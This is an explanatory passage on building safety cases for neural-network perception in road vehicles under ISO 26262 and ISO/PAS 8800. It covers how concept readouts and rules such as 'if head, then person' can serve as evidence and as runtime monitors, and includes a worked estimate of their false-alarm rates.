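A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Schwalbe and Schels drew up a template for neural networks under ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles. They consider the methods it recommends insufficient for neural networks, whose systematic faults are hard to find. Simplified, the part about such faults looks like this:

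```
Systematic faults in the network are unlikely
├─ It performs safely on a representative test set
├─ It is robust to relevant small input changes
└─ It uses the correct concepts and relations
   ├─ It uses the essential concepts
   └─ It reasons sensibly
      ├─ It includes known rules
      └─ The rules extracted from it make sense
```

Concept evidence supports the claim about correct concepts and relations. A readout for heads belongs under "essential concepts", and a check of the head-and-person rule under "known rules". Test performance and robustness need separate evidence. Elsewhere in the template, developers must also show that they followed the standard's process and that the system prevents, detects or mitigates any remaining faults.

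The template calls for checking whether the network *uses* the essential concepts, but a readout shows only that a layer carries them. Schwalbe and Schels tested readouts for the digits on speed-limit signs, using a small classifier for 15 kinds of traffic sign. For the digit 3, the best average IoU was 0.47. This is some evidence that the layer represents the digit, but they didn't remove that representation to see whether the classifier started to confuse speed limits. They also proposed steps to enforce rules through training and to prove them, but carried out neither.

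### ISO/PAS 8800 and later guidance

The template predates ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the first ISO document written specifically for AI in road vehicles. The document covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers use it together with ISO 26262, and also need ISO 21448 if the system has complex sensors. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as when a camera can't see well enough in fog.

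ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a safety claim. According to the scope text of the Swedish edition, SIS's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2025), the document doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. Developers therefore have to justify for themselves why a concept readout counts as evidence.

A safety argument could use such evidence. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists recommended starting points for AI safety requirements, including safety analyses and weaknesses discovered in operation. If a detector has missed partly hidden pedestrians, for instance, an engineer could turn the head-and-person rule into a requirement. It is harder to decide how accurate the rule must be. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*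 (2025) points out that developers of Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under limited conditions, lack the target error rates for the AI component that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes they already have.

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, examined what kinds of explanation the standards call for. They note that ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property and requires a safety analysis that identifies errors, faults and insufficiencies. They derived 19 criteria for explanations from this document, the two other standards and a guidance document called AMLAS. One criterion requires an explanation to contain a directed chain from a condition, such as glare, to the hazardous behaviour. A list of important features can't meet that criterion, however accurate it is.

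Priyadershi and colleagues scored six types of explanation, but not concept rules. By their reasoning, a rule such as "if head, then person" would probably also fail the causal criterion, because it relates two readouts without specifying what causes what. Experiments that change a unit and measure the effect on the output come closer to meeting it. Concept rules better fit the criteria for on-road monitoring, which require a signal that is quick to compute and can detect anomalies. These conclusions depend on a strict reading of "cause", and the researchers acknowledge that other readings would favour no particular method.

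An explanation of the right type can also be wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues altered 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways and fitted a causal graph to an end-to-end driving model's responses. Fog, rain, motion blur and a blocked sensor never appeared in the graph, although a direct comparison of clean and altered clips found an effect for all seven alterations.

### When the readout is wrong

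The main objection to concept rules is that they are only as sound as their readouts. If the head readout responds to footballs, the rule raises a false alarm wherever there is a football and no person. If the readout misses heads in profile, the rule holds for them whether or not the detector found the person. The objection also applies to formal proofs, because they cover the readout's values but don't establish that those values correspond to real heads.

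The usual reply is that a contradiction is still useful, even if it doesn't show which output is wrong. Suppose a detector processes 10,000 image regions, of which 1,000 contain a pedestrian, and misses 50 of those pedestrians. The head readout detects 60% of pedestrians and responds falsely in 1% of the other regions, where the detector correctly reports nobody. If the readout's misses are independent of the detector's, the rule catches 30 of the 50 missed pedestrians and raises 90 false alarms. Only a quarter of the alarms are correct, but a region with an alarm is 50 times as likely as a random region to contain a missed pedestrian.

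However, the readout and the detector share most of their layers, so they will often miss the same pedestrians. If the readout finds only 10% of the pedestrians that the detector missed, the rule catches five, and about one alarm in 19 is correct. Like the cyclist unit, such a rule could still help engineers choose recordings to review, and it needs no new labels.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes a similar case for runtime monitors in general. It presents its monitor, FAME, as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 that logs violations so that developers can improve the model or its specification. This is the developers' argument, not a certification. A concept rule's log would also be incomplete, since it would omit 45 of the 50 missed pedestrians in the example with shared misses.
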